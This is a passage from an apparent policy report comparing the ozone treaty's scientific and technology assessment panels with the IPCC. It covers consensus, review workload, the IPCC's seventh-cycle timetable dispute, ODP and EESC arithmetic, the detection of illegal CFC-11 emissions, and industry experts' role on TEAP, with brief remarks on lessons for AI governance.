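Government approval has an advantage, though, because once governments have agreed on a summary, they usually don't dispute it in the UN climate negotiations, which also work by consensus. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) describes the IPCC's core function as creating a consensus with both scientific authority and political legitimacy.

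The ozone panel gives up that advantage. Governments don't have to approve its estimate of HFC-23 emissions, for instance, which may make it a little easier for them to keep asking for further analysis. But it's hard to say how much difference approval would make, since governments have approved many IPCC summaries and still disagreed about what to do.

The SAP's independence is also limited, since governments suggest some of its experts and employ some of its leaders. But governments can't rewrite its conclusions at the final meeting, where political pressure would do the most obvious damage.

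### Is the ozone panel really leaner?

The table below compares the 2022 ozone assessment with the IPCC's sixth assessment cycle, the latest it has completed. The IPCC dates come from Carbon Brief, and the IPCC figures for authors, papers and pages come from Buck and colleagues. The comment total is the sum of the IPCC's own counts for its three main reports.

| | Ozone assessment, 2022 | IPCC, sixth cycle |
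|---|---|---|
| People | About 230 scientists, including over 100 reviewers | More than 700 selected authors, many more contributing authors and thousands of reviewers |
| Literature | About 60 pages of references | Tens of thousands of papers |
| Review comments | Over 3,500 | About 200,000 |
| Length | Just over 500 pages | About 8,000 pages |
| Start to finish | Early 2020 to the end of 2022 | October 2015 to March 2023 |
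| Who approves the summary | 74 authors, editors, reviewers and other experts | Member governments, with some of the authors |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IPCC, which covers much more ground. Its three working groups report on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Three separate panels do the equivalent work for ozone, and the table includes only one of them. The IPCC's sixth cycle also produced several special reports.

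The IPCC's working group on physical science is a fairer match for the SAP. By the IPCC's count, that group's report had 234 authors and review editors and drew about 78,000 comments, or roughly 330 per person. The ozone assessment's 230 scientists include reviewers. Excluding 100 reviewers leaves about 130 authors, editors and organizers, with about 27 comments per person.

So an IPCC author handles around twelve times as many comments as an ozone assessment author. The true ratio is probably lower, since the ozone count seems to cover only the first drafts, while the IPCC count covers more than one round and includes comments from governments. But these differences in counting can't explain the whole gap.

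Receiving fewer comments has drawbacks as well as benefits. The ozone assessment received about 7 comments per page, compared with about 25 for the IPCC's sixth cycle. Some of the IPCC's extra comments are surely repetitive or politically motivated, but others will have caught mistakes. A small specialist field can perhaps manage with less outside review because its members know each other's work well, but that closeness could also give them shared blind spots.

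Ozone assessments are quicker to produce than IPCC reports, but the two differ less in speed than in size. The 2022 ozone assessment was due 20 months after its revised chapter outlines and 25 months after the first draft outline. The nearest equivalent starting point for the IPCC is September 2017, when governments agreed on the timetable for the sixth assessment cycle. The first working group report came out 47 months later and the third 55 months later.

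A wait of about four years between the timetable and the first working group report seems to be normal for the IPCC. The gap was 47 months in both the fifth and sixth cycles, although IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and an unusually large number of reports.

Counting from when the authors start, the current ozone assessment has a shorter schedule than the IPCC's next report. The chapter teams for the 2026 ozone assessment formed in January and February 2025 and have until December 2026 to finish, about 23 months. The IPCC selected the authors for its seventh cycle in August 2025, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026). On the fastest schedule now under discussion, the first of their reports would be ready in April 2028, after 32 months.

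The ozone process can therefore fairly be called "leaner" in people and paperwork, but the word is more misleading about speed. A major ozone assessment still takes about two years to write, or nearly three including preparation, and the next one follows four years later.

The four-year interval is partly a choice, however. The Protocol requires an assessment "at least" every four years, and the SAP's early reports came out in 1989, 1991 and 1994, when the science was changing quickly and the parties were still adding chemicals to the treaty. The panel settled into a four-year interval only after that. It can also publish between assessments, as it did in 2021 with a special report on unexpected emissions of CFC-11. The IPCC produces special reports too, but the parties can ask the SAP for a short update and get it within a year.

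### The dispute over the IPCC's next reports

Governments control the IPCC's calendar as well as the wording of its summaries, and this has caused serious trouble since 2024. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, but members still haven't agreed when its three main reports should come out. In all six earlier cycles, they settled the timetable within two years. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports Antigua and Barbuda's complaint that the timetable is usually a procedural matter that governments don't negotiate at all.

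The argument is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends in November 2028, and dozens of countries want all three reports to be ready by then. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are the most vocal supporters of a slower schedule, in which the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions would come out after the stocktake.

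Those who want more time say a tight schedule shuts out developing countries. Their researchers face more obstacles to getting published, so an early cut-off for new papers hurts them most. Their governments also have fewer people to review several long drafts at once. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, has argued that the schedule doesn't give researchers in developing countries enough time to complete and publish studies. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC has a broader purpose than supplying the stocktake.

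Supporters of the faster schedule reply that it isn't especially rushed, because this cycle includes fewer special reports than the last. The scientists who lead the working groups say they deliberately overlapped the reviews so that experts could see two drafts side by side.

A government that asks for more time may have a good argument and also welcome the delay. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there is clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments about inclusion are legitimate.

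At the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven possible schedules to four, under which the last of the three reports would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. They did not choose among the four. They also failed to agree on a budget, which Carbon Brief says left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis".

The members met again online in the first week of December. Early on December 4 they agreed on a budget for 2027, but they put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had said in April that all three reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If that is still right, the delay has more or less committed them to the slower schedule.

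The scientists have kept writing during the dispute. Skea said in the spring that it had not yet delayed the science, because the competing schedules diverge only during 2027. But Robert Vautard, one of the heads of the physical science group, told *Le Figaro* after the December meeting that the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

The ozone panel has avoided this kind of fight, partly because of the treaty. Article 6 sets a maximum interval between assessments, so a report is due even if the parties are quarrelling. The parties set the deadline before drafting starts, in the same decision as the questions the panel must answer, and the co-chairs organize the rest.

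The date of an ozone assessment also matters less, which probably helps. The assessment feeds into annual meetings, so one that arrives a few months late can inform the next meeting instead. If an IPCC report misses the stocktake, the next one is five years later. The parties to the ozone treaty might well delay assessments if they had as much to gain from doing so.

### How the authors reach agreement

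Scientists can soften their own conclusions even when governments are kept out of the final meeting. Historians and social scientists have studied how this happens.

The fullest account is *Discerning Experts* (2019), by Michael Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Keynyn Brysse, who interviewed Harris. The book examines assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, and finds that assessment authors feel strong pressure to present a single view. Many fear that officials will mistake open disagreement for ignorance and use it as an excuse to do nothing.

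Oreskes, Oppenheimer and their co-author Dale Jamieson explained in *Scientific American* that year how this can bias the result. Suppose most experts think a quantity lies between 1 and 10, but a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone can accept that values from 1 to 10 are possible, so the report gives that range as the consensus. The possibility of 100 disappears without anyone acting in bad faith, even though it may matter most to people planning for the worst.

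In 2007 the IPCC left the full effects of faster ice-sheet flow out of its range for future sea-level rise, because the published research gave no agreed way to estimate them. The IPCC disclosed the omission in its report, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily have taken the top of the range for the worst case.

Something similar could happen in ozone science. Harris values how assessments test whether a result fits with the other evidence. This is usually a good way to catch mistakes, but occasionally the result that doesn't fit is the important one, as it was with the ozone hole.

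Ozone assessments don't always underestimate the danger. The SAP was just as cautious about announcing good news in 2022, when it said that it had low confidence in the signs of recovery outside the Antarctic. Its 1994 estimate of the harm from methyl bromide turned out to be too high.

Good meetings can counteract some of the pressure to agree. Harris remembers that at the Ozone Trends Panel's chapter meetings, even a doctoral student could ask very basic questions about someone's method and keep the respect of senior colleagues. Such questions would have seemed odd at an ordinary seminar. Harris also singles out two members, Richard Stolarski of NASA and Mack McFarland of the CFC producer DuPont, who were good at asking the question that moved an argument forward.

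This kind of exchange is easier in a chapter team than in a hall with more than a hundred national delegations, and that ease is a better reason to have a small panel than speed is. But a small group can also agree too quickly. *Discerning Experts* recommends that assessments stop treating consensus as the goal and report disagreements. A panel of either size could do that if the people approving the summary were willing to leave the disagreements in.

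## How ozone scientists measure the problem and check what countries report

Ozone scientists also find it easier to agree because they share a few simple measures. They have a score for the harm that a tonne of each gas does, and a running total of the chlorine and bromine available to destroy ozone. They can also estimate from air samples how much of a gas the world emits in a year, so they don't have to rely on what countries report.

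### Scoring each gas against CFC-11

Scientists score each gas by its ozone depletion potential (ODP), which is 1 for CFC-11. They estimate it with models of the atmosphere and count all the ozone that a tonne of the gas will ever destroy, even if that takes a century.

A gas has a high ozone depletion potential (ODP) if it contains a lot of chlorine or bromine and lasts long enough to reach the stratosphere. HCFC-22 contains chlorine but mostly breaks down lower in the atmosphere, so the treaty gives it an ODP of only 0.055. Halon-1301, which is used to put out fires, has an ODP of 10 because it contains bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine.

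The treaty's limits on production and consumption use these scores. A country multiplies the tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ODP, so 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55. It then adds up the results for each group of chemicals. The country can choose which chemicals in a group to cut first, as long as the group's total stays under the limit.

The same arithmetic shows the importance of gases that the treaty doesn't cover. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, destroys little ozone per tonne, but people emit millions of tonnes of it. WMO reported in the 2022 assessment that human emissions of nitrous oxide in 2020, weighted by ODP, were more than twice those of all CFCs combined.

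A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is an estimate and can change a lot. The 1998 assessment lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, but later assessments raised it back to nearly 0.6, so the figure the parties originally relied on now looks about right.

A bigger limitation is that an ODP doesn't measure when the damage happens. Methyl bromide destroys ozone within a few years of release, while CFC-12 does so over more than a century. A government that wants to know when the ozone layer will recover needs a measure that changes from year to year.

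### Adding up the chlorine and bromine

That measure is equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). It combines all the ozone-depleting gases into a single concentration, as if chlorine were doing all the damage. Scientists calculate it by working out a contribution for each gas and adding the contributions together:

EESC = sum over all gases of (C × n × f × a)

- C is the gas's concentration near the ground some years earlier, because air takes time to reach the stratosphere. The delay is about three years for the middle latitudes and between five and six for the poles.
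- n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in each molecule.
- f is the fraction of those atoms that the gas has released by the time the air arrives.
- a is 1 for chlorine and about 60 for bromine, to allow for the extra damage that bromine does.

Concentrations are in parts per trillion (ppt), meaning molecules of the gas per trillion molecules of air. Here is the calculation for two gases at middle latitudes in 2020, with approximate values:

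| | CFC-11 | Methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration three years earlier (C) | 229 ppt | 6.6 ppt |
| Atoms per molecule (n) | 3 chlorine | 1 bromine |
| Fraction released (f) | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Weight (a) | 1 | 60 |
| Contribution to EESC | 323 ppt | 238 ppt |

CFC-11 and methyl bromide together contribute about 560 ppt. The air holds around 35 times as much CFC-11 as methyl bromide, yet CFC-11 contributes only about a third more. Most methyl bromide comes from natural sources, so even a complete ban would remove only a small part of its contribution.

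Scientists use the 1980 level of EESC as the benchmark for recovery, which Reimann and colleagues put at 1,071 ppt for the middle latitudes. The level was already above zero because some chlorine and bromine came from natural sources and industry had added more by then.

Scientists can use EESC to express a policy's effect in years. Suppose a measure lowers the concentration of methyl bromide by 0.5 ppt. EESC then falls by 0.5 × 0.60 × 60, or 18 ppt. If EESC is declining by about 9 ppt a year as it approaches the 1980 level, it will reach that level two years sooner. These are round numbers for illustration, and the real calculation applies the same principle to every gas, year by year.

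### A menu of options for the parties

The Scientific Assessment Panel (SAP) runs this calculation for several policies and gives the parties the results. The estimates in the 2022 assessment were:

| Change from the baseline | Effect on the return of EESC to its 1980 level at middle latitudes |
|---|---|
| End all emissions from feedstocks | Almost 4 years sooner |
| End methyl bromide emissions from quarantine and pre-shipment uses | 2 years sooner |
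| End all human emissions of long-lived ozone-depleting substances in 2023 | About 16 years sooner |

The last row is an upper limit on what the parties could achieve by controlling these gases. Most of it comes from "banks", the gas still inside old refrigerators, insulating foam and other products. Nobody could collect all of this gas, because it is spread over a vast number of buildings and appliances. Controlling emissions from feedstocks and quarantine uses would achieve less, but governments can regulate those activities directly.

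The table leaves out costs, which the technology panel covers, and gases that are too short-lived or too different to fit easily into the calculation. For those gases, the SAP estimates the effect on ozone itself, in Dobson units. Dichloromethane, an industrial solvent outside the treaty, lowers global average ozone by about 1 unit at current emission levels. That is about half the gain from ending every long-lived emission in the table's last row, which would add about 2 units, averaged over 2023 to 2070.

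In their 2026 study, Reimann and colleagues project that EESC at middle latitudes will return to its 1980 level in 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) if feedstocks keep leaking at the current rate, compared with 2065 if there were no feedstock emissions. This eight-year delay is about twice what the SAP estimated in 2022.

Much of this depends on how fast the chemical industry grows. The 2026 study assumes that use of several feedstocks will grow until 2034 or 2050, depending on the chemical, and then level off. In 2022, the SAP treated growing use of carbon tetrachloride, the feedstock that matters most for ozone, as an additional risk, and warned that it could roughly double the amount in the air by 2100 compared with the panel's baseline.

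According to the study, EESC would return to its 1980 level in 2066 if factories cut their leaks to 0.5% of production, the level the treaty's negotiators had assumed. That is only a year later than with no leaks, so governments could get most of the benefit without banning feedstocks.

These dates are for EESC, which measures chlorine and bromine rather than ozone. The SAP projects that ozone itself will recover decades earlier over most of the world, around 2040, mainly because carbon dioxide warms the air near the ground but cools the upper stratosphere. This slows the reactions that destroy ozone there, so ozone can recover while chlorine is still high. An eight-year delay in the EESC date therefore doesn't mean that ozone everywhere will recover eight years later.

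The dates also depend heavily on how much gas is left in banks. The SAP pushed back its EESC date by six years between the 2018 and 2022 assessments, mostly because a new method gave larger estimates of the banks. That revision is bigger than the effect of either of the first two policies in the table. But the comparison between policies is more reliable than the dates, because an error in bank size moves both the date with the policy and the date without it in the same direction.

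### Working out emissions from the air

For a bottom-up estimate of emissions, analysts take the reported production of a gas, estimate what share escapes during manufacture and use, and add leaks from banks. Errors in the reports or the assumed leak rates carry over into the estimate.

The simplest top-down estimate treats the atmosphere as one well-mixed box. Emissions add gas to the box and natural processes remove it, so:

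emissions in a year = change in the amount of gas in the air + amount in the air ÷ atmospheric lifetime

The second term is the amount that natural processes remove each year. Scientists call the total amount in the air the burden.

CFC-11 is a good example because it has a long lifetime, about 52 years, and scientists measure it well. Each part per trillion (ppt) in the global atmosphere corresponds to about 24,000 tonnes of the gas. In 2020 the average concentration was around 224 ppt and was falling by roughly 2.3 ppt a year.

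- Change in the burden: −2.3 × 24 = −55 thousand tonnes
- Removal: 224 × 24 ÷ 52 = 103 thousand tonnes
- Emissions: 103 − 55 = 48 thousand tonnes

The SAP's estimate for 2020 was 45 ± 10 thousand tonnes, so the one-box model works quite well. Researchers usually divide the atmosphere into several boxes, or simulate it in three dimensions, to allow for the time air takes to mix.

The example shows why a gas can become scarcer while people are still emitting it. It also shows that the uncertainty comes from the gas's lifetime. Changing the lifetime by five years changes the emissions estimate by about 10 thousand tonnes, as much as the SAP's whole margin of error.

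But a wrong lifetime would shift the estimates for 2019 and 2020 by almost the same amount. Scientists can therefore be much more confident about whether emissions rose or fell than about their exact level. This mattered a great deal when CFC-11 emissions started to rise.

### How scientists caught the illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 went mainly into insulating foam. The treaty required every country to end production by 2010, with minor exceptions, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The remaining emissions should have come from banks, meaning the gas still held in existing products, and declined slowly as the old foam leaked.

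In May 2018, Steve Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. They had measured the gas at remote sites around the world, far from factories, where the air is representative of the global average. Its concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast.

In a simple box model, the slower decline in CFC-11 corresponded to an increase in emissions of 13 ± 5 thousand tonnes a year, or about 25%. But emissions might not have changed. CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so if shifting winds carried less of it there, its concentration near the ground would also fall more slowly. The one-box equation cannot distinguish this from a rise in emissions.

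Montzka's team also found that the difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a new source in the north, where most industry is, would increase the difference. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial chemicals, as it would if they were arriving in the same polluted air.

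Three-dimensional simulations confirmed that emissions had risen, but suggested that changes in the stratosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase. Banks were an unlikely explanation, because ageing foam would have had to start leaking much faster for no clear reason. The team concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

The measurements at remote sites couldn't show who was emitting the CFC-11. To find out, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used two stations close to the likely sources, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there sample the air many times a day. When the wind comes from a place that emits CFC-11, the concentration jumps above its background level. The researchers used weather data to simulate where each batch of air had been, then calculated which pattern of emissions best explained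 the jumps.

They published their results in *Nature* in May 2019, a year after the first paper. Emissions from eastern China were 7 ± 3 thousand tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The team found no significant rise in the other regions it could check, but many regions could not be checked.

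Governments and campaigners acted before the second paper appeared. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. Chinese authorities began inspecting foam makers and chemical plants. That November the parties asked the SAP and the technology panel to look into the emissions and their possible sources.

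Emissions then fell quickly. WMO's 2022 assessment estimated that they had risen from about 57 thousand tonnes in 2012 to 78 thousand in 2017, a larger increase than Montzka's team first calculated. By 2019 they were down to about 45 thousand, and eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the drop. Two papers in *Nature* documented the fall in February 2021, and the SAP published a special report on the episode the same year.

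The first paper came more than five years after the increase began. Detection was slow because 13 thousand tonnes, though it looks like a large violation, is only about half a part per trillion in a gas with a concentration of around 230. The team needed several years of data to be sure that it wasn't looking at natural variation. Once the rise was public, scientists located the main source within a year, and emissions had largely returned to their old level in about the same time.

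Nobody can prove that publication caused the fall, but it probably contributed, because the drop was sharp and occurred in the suspected region just after publication and the inspections.

### What the episode cost, and what nobody knows

Monitoring revealed the extra CFC-11 emissions before they did much harm. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a 2019 modelling study, compared simulations with and without the extra emissions up to that point and found almost no difference in ozone.

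The long-term damage to the ozone layer depends on how the CFC-11 was used. Makers of insulating foam trap most of the gas in their product, and it leaks out over decades. If the CFC-11 went into foam, the emissions that scientists detected were only part of what the factories made. The 2019 study estimated that the Antarctic ozone hole would recover about two years later if the gas went into foam and production took another ten years to end.

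Production seems to have ended much sooner than that. WMO estimates that the emissions from 2012 to 2019 will delay the return of EESC at middle latitudes by about a year. But it also calculates that the unreported production added between 146,000 and 1.32 million tonnes to the bank. Another million tonnes would delay the return by almost four more years. If the effect is roughly proportional, the hidden foam could delay it by about half a year to about five years. There is no practical way to measure how much of this foam there is.

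The measurements showed that the official figures were wrong, but not why. A government can report zero production because it is hiding production or because it doesn't know about illegal factories on its territory, and the measurements would be the same either way. Luke Western, who works with the monitoring network AGAGE, said of other problems its measurements have revealed, "Often, it's just a mistake" (Winn, 2026, *The Ozone Layer Is Healing, But There's a Hidden Catch*).

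The discovery came from scientists who had been sampling the air routinely for decades, starting long before anyone suspected a violation, although the case is sometimes described as a success for the assessment panels. The SAP judged the evidence and presented it to the parties in a form they had requested. Without the measurements, it would have had little to check the countries' reports against, and there is no comparable measurement for AI.

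### The gaps in the monitoring network

Scientists could trace the CFC-11 partly because it came from eastern China, which is close to the stations at Gosan and Hateruma and often upwind of them. If the factories had been somewhere without such a station nearby, the rise would still have shown up in the global average, but finding the source would have depended much more on campaigners and inspectors.

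The SAP found evidence of significant recent emissions from the Arabian and Indian subcontinents, but much of the rest of the increase has no clear origin. WMO said in 2022 that it could not tell whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, because the gaps in the station network and the uncertainty about banks were too large. The lack of stations also makes it hard to find the missing HFC-23.

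For HFCs as a group, the gap is even wider. In 2019 the reports that developed countries made under the UN climate convention covered only about a third of the emissions that scientists inferred from the atmosphere. Most of this isn't cheating, because the other countries didn't have to report in the same way. Measurements can fill in some of what is missing, but after adding the available estimates for developing countries, the SAP still couldn't assign about 40% of the total to any country. (That figure excludes HFC-23 and weights each gas by its effect on the climate.)

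Satellites measure how ozone, reactive chlorine and water vapour vary with height, which instruments on the ground can't do nearly as well on a global scale. The SAP warned in 2022 that several of these instruments would be retired within a few years and that, unless someone replaced them, scientists would be less able to explain changes in ozone. Some of the instruments also track how air moves through the stratosphere, and losing that information could make emissions estimates less certain too, because a change in the winds can look like a change in emissions, as it did in the CFC-11 case.

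In a September 2026 bulletin, WMO warned that the network of ground stations measuring the ozone layer itself is also shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). WMO also described the 2025 ozone hole in the bulletin as one of the smallest in decades. Such good news may make funding harder to find, although the ozone layer will need monitoring for at least another forty years.

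The parties have been discussing better regional monitoring since 2021, after the CFC-11 case. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the unsuccessful talks in Kigali in November 2026 covered who would govern and pay for new stations, how to share the data, and who would be liable if something went wrong. The parties disagreed on several points, including the arrangements for host countries. Potential hosts have some reason to be careful, because a station that can trace a neighbour's emissions may well detect the host's too.

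## How the technology panel used industry experts

The parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) whether factories could do without the gases they were emitting. Measurements of the air can show the emissions, but not whether the factories need the gases. Most of the people who can answer that question work for the companies that would have to change.

Governments dealing with frontier AI also need to know which safeguards work, what they cost and how quickly developers could adopt them, and AI companies hold much of that knowledge. If TEAP got honest answers from industry, it may therefore be a more useful precedent for AI than the scientific panel. It seems to have got them on CFCs, but its record on methyl bromide and feedstocks is worse.

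### Two studies that put the limit too low

After banning CFCs in most spray cans, US regulators wanted to know how much further they could restrict the chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the National Academy of Sciences for more advice and paid the Rand Corporation, a research institute, to study the economics (Rabin, *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons*, 1981).

The answers were discouraging. Rand concluded that the US could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25%, whatever it was willing to pay. The Academy, which published *Protection against depletion of stratospheric ozone by chlorofluorocarbons* (1979), had a committee on alternatives that put the limit at 50%. Both figures come from Edward Parson's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. (Parson dates both studies to 1979, while Rabin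 gives June 1980 for the Rand report.)

Both groups had surveyed and interviewed companies, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. But people who thought larger cuts were possible couldn't prove it, because they lacked the technical knowledge to rebut the companies' claims.

Rand's researchers looked at how far existing technology could reduce CFC use. According to Rabin, they thought regulators could require recycling in some foam factories, better equipment for solvents, and substitute products for some kinds of refrigeration. They found nothing that would work for car air conditioning or building insulation. Demand for CFCs was growing by about 7% a year, so even if regulators adopted every feasible standard, use would keep rising, only more slowly.

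*Technical Options for Reducing Chlorofluorocarbon Emissions* (Mooz, Dole et al., 1982), a follow-up for Rand, examined about 100 methods of reducing emissions and found nine that the country could adopt without serious economic harm. These nine could cut emissions by about a third.

These estimates may have described the technology of the time fairly, but they were poor guides to what industry could do if it had to. Parson notes that within 15 years of the treaty, its members had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%. But before the treaty, companies had little reason to look for new options. According to Gareau's *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (2010), DuPont and Imperial Chemical Industries stopped their research on substitutes in 1981 because of the cost.

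Some of industry's claims were false. European spray-can makers denied that alternatives to CFCs existed, even though European products sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the US ban (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

The lead author, Stephen Andersen, worked at the EPA in the 1980s and later helped run the technology panel. The agency usually hired academic consultants to show that a change was feasible, then left them to argue with the companies' experts. Andersen preferred to recruit respected experts from companies that were already looking for solutions.

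In 1987 a team of this kind, with members from five countries, identified substitutes that would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. CFCs cost under $2 a kilogram, so this increase was less alarming than it sounds. The team also estimated that containing and recycling refrigerants and solvents would cost less than the new chemicals and could start sooner.

### How the panel organized its work

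Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, set up the treaty's first panels in 1988. Andersen and a Canadian, Victor Buxton, became co-chairs of the technology panel and could recruit its members themselves instead of relying on governments' nominations. After the first assessment, the panel merged with a separate economics panel to form TEAP.

The co-chairs divided the work by use, with separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams, aerosols and so on. Each group examined whether a particular technology could replace a chemical in a given application. An engineer can answer that question much more easily than Rand's question of how far a whole country could cut CFCs. Most members came from companies that used the chemicals. Others came from industry associations, governments, universities and environmental groups.

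At first the panel excluded experts from the companies that made CFCs. Parson attributes this contentious decision to negotiators' mistrust of producers after years of obstruction. A company that only uses a chemical may accept any substitute that works, but the chemical's producer stands to lose a product.

The panel admitted the producers' experts in 1990, after it had finished its first assessment. By then the producers' interests had changed. Gareau writes that the largest producers had begun closing CFC plants and were selling substitutes that could earn up to ten times as much. Even so, Gareau says, producers could sit only on the groups for particular uses, not on the panel that oversaw them.

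The groups are now called technical options committees. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which the parties adopted in 2012, sets out the current rules. TEAP should have 18 to 22 members and each committee about 20, with around half from developing countries. The parties nominate and appoint TEAP's members, so governments now have more say over its membership than Tolba gave them. Each committee's co-chairs appoint its other members, in consultation with TEAP and the governments concerned. Nobody who currently represents a government under the treaty can serve.

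Meetings are closed to observers, and outsiders don't normally see the drafts. Each committee works by consensus but must include minority views in its report. TEAP can add comments, but it forwards the report to the parties unchanged except for agreed corrections. The rules also bar the panel from addressing policy, including judging the merits of a country's own plans.

### A record of faster cuts

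By 2002 TEAP had completed four full assessments and many smaller studies. Parson writes that the panel often found industries could cut "further and faster" than people had believed, and that these judgments usually proved accurate or even slightly cautious. Critics called the panel too timid about as often as they called it too bold. Companies consistently stayed ahead of the legal limits.

Halons, the gases in fire extinguishers, are a good example. According to Gareau, the halon committee could not at first agree on a full phase-out because the alternatives were imperfect, so it settled on a 60% cut. But very little halon was used to fight fires. Andersen and colleagues say testing and training accounted for 90% of emissions.

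One of the committee's co-chairs ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the body that set American halon standards. Together they arranged the research and demonstrations needed to stop using the gas in tests and training. Members of the solvents committee added that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronic equipment. The real danger in a computer room was losing data, which companies could avoid by keeping copies elsewhere. The parties ended halon production in developed countries in 1994, two years before they did so for any other ozone-depleting substance.

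Parson concludes from cases like this that assessing technology differs from assessing science because the assessors can change what they are assessing. A chemist who writes about the ozone layer doesn't change it, but engineers who meet to judge whether their industries need halon may work out how to do without it and then persuade their colleagues back home.

If TEAP's members helped to make their own forecasts come true, the panel's record is more impressive as a contribution to the cuts, but the accuracy of its forecasts is weaker evidence of good judgment. The parties probably didn't mind, since they wanted the cuts more than they wanted accurate forecasts.

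The panel also made mistakes. Andersen and colleagues think the parties moved too slowly on halons and allowed large surpluses to build up, so airlines saw no need to switch. They also say the foam committee promoted fluorocarbons too strongly and dismissed market information about a rival product. The refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons, which are flammable but can be made safe to use. These admissions are credible because Andersen co-chaired the panel and had reason to defend it.

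### Why the companies took part

Companies don't normally lend their best engineers to people who may regulate them. Parson argues that they did so for ozone because of three conditions:

- The problems were too hard for one company to solve alone, but narrow enough for organizers to know whose expertise they needed.
- The experts had overlapping knowledge and different interests. If someone exaggerated the merits of one solvent, a person who sold or used another could spot it. Makers of substitutes wanted a quick switch, and the companies that would have to pay for it had reason to resist one that was too quick.
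- Taking part brought private benefits. These had to be strong enough to attract good people, but not so strong that members spent their time manoeuvring against each other.

The third condition can fail in two ways. When companies believed they could block further controls, they didn't take part seriously, and the reports were weak. Experts also stopped sharing what they knew when a judgment looked likely to determine whether a particular firm succeeded or failed. For this reason, Parson's proposal for similar panels on climate change listed steel-making and household appliances as suitable topics, but not gas turbines or solar cells, where a better design can give a company a decisive advantage.

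The most important benefit to companies was help in obeying the law. The panel began work soon after the 1987 treaty committed industrial countries to halving their use of CFCs. American companies had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans, so to meet the target they needed new ways to clean circuit boards and cool buildings. More cuts were probably coming. The working groups let companies work on the problem with others who understood it, and protected them from antitrust law, which normally limits cooperation between competitors.

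So the companies began cooperating after they faced the threat of binding cuts. Members also learned where new markets were opening up and enjoyed working with the best people in their field, but Parson thinks the need to comply was what "got them in the door initially".

Andersen and colleagues give a more favorable account of industry, in which leading companies saw the phase-out as a moral duty and a business opportunity. What companies did partly supports this. In 1988 AT&T, Nortel and Seiko Epson began pledging to stop using CFC solvents, and car makers announced a switch to a new refrigerant before it was in commercial production. But these steps came after the treaty, when it was clear that the rules would get stricter.

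Earlier voluntary action usually followed other kinds of pressure. SC Johnson took CFCs out of its spray cans in the 1970s, when consumers were boycotting them, and fast-food chains turned against CFC foam packaging when activists targeted it. Companies nearly always faced some threat, then, but it didn't have to come from a treaty. Parson allows that modest rules, or a credible prospect of them, might be enough to get companies involved.

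The contrast between 1979 and 1989 fits this explanation but can't prove it, because the science had also become much more alarming by 1989. Methyl bromide is a better test because it came under the same treaty and panel.

### Methyl bromide, where the method broke down

In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40% of the world total. Growers used about half of that to sterilize soil before planting two crops, Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Eliminating methyl bromide looked like the best single step still open to the parties. Parson wrote in a 2003 history of the treaty, which Gareau quotes, that under certain conditions each 10% cut in emissions could do as much good as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by three years.

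TEAP's methyl bromide committee included the chemical's producers from the start and had 65 members when it reported in 1994. Jonathan Banks, one of its chairs, later pointed out that these companies made no alternatives and so had "no business interest in alternatives". The producers and many users fought for a report saying that nothing could replace methyl bromide, and they attacked the committee's report when it didn't say that. The organizers said they had feared this kind of obstruction from CFC producers but never encountered it after those producers joined.

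Gareau's account gives the committee's findings and the decisions around them:

| Year | What the committee thought possible | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Most members: a 50% cut by 2001. Others: a complete end, or a cut of only a few per cent | Agreed on a 25% cut by 2001 in industrial countries and an exemption for critical farm uses |
| 1997 | A 75% cut | Agreed to end use in industrial countries by 2005, apart from exemptions |
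| 1998 | Alternatives for 95% of uses, and no crop that needed the chemical | The European Union resolved in 1999 to ban all use in 2005 |
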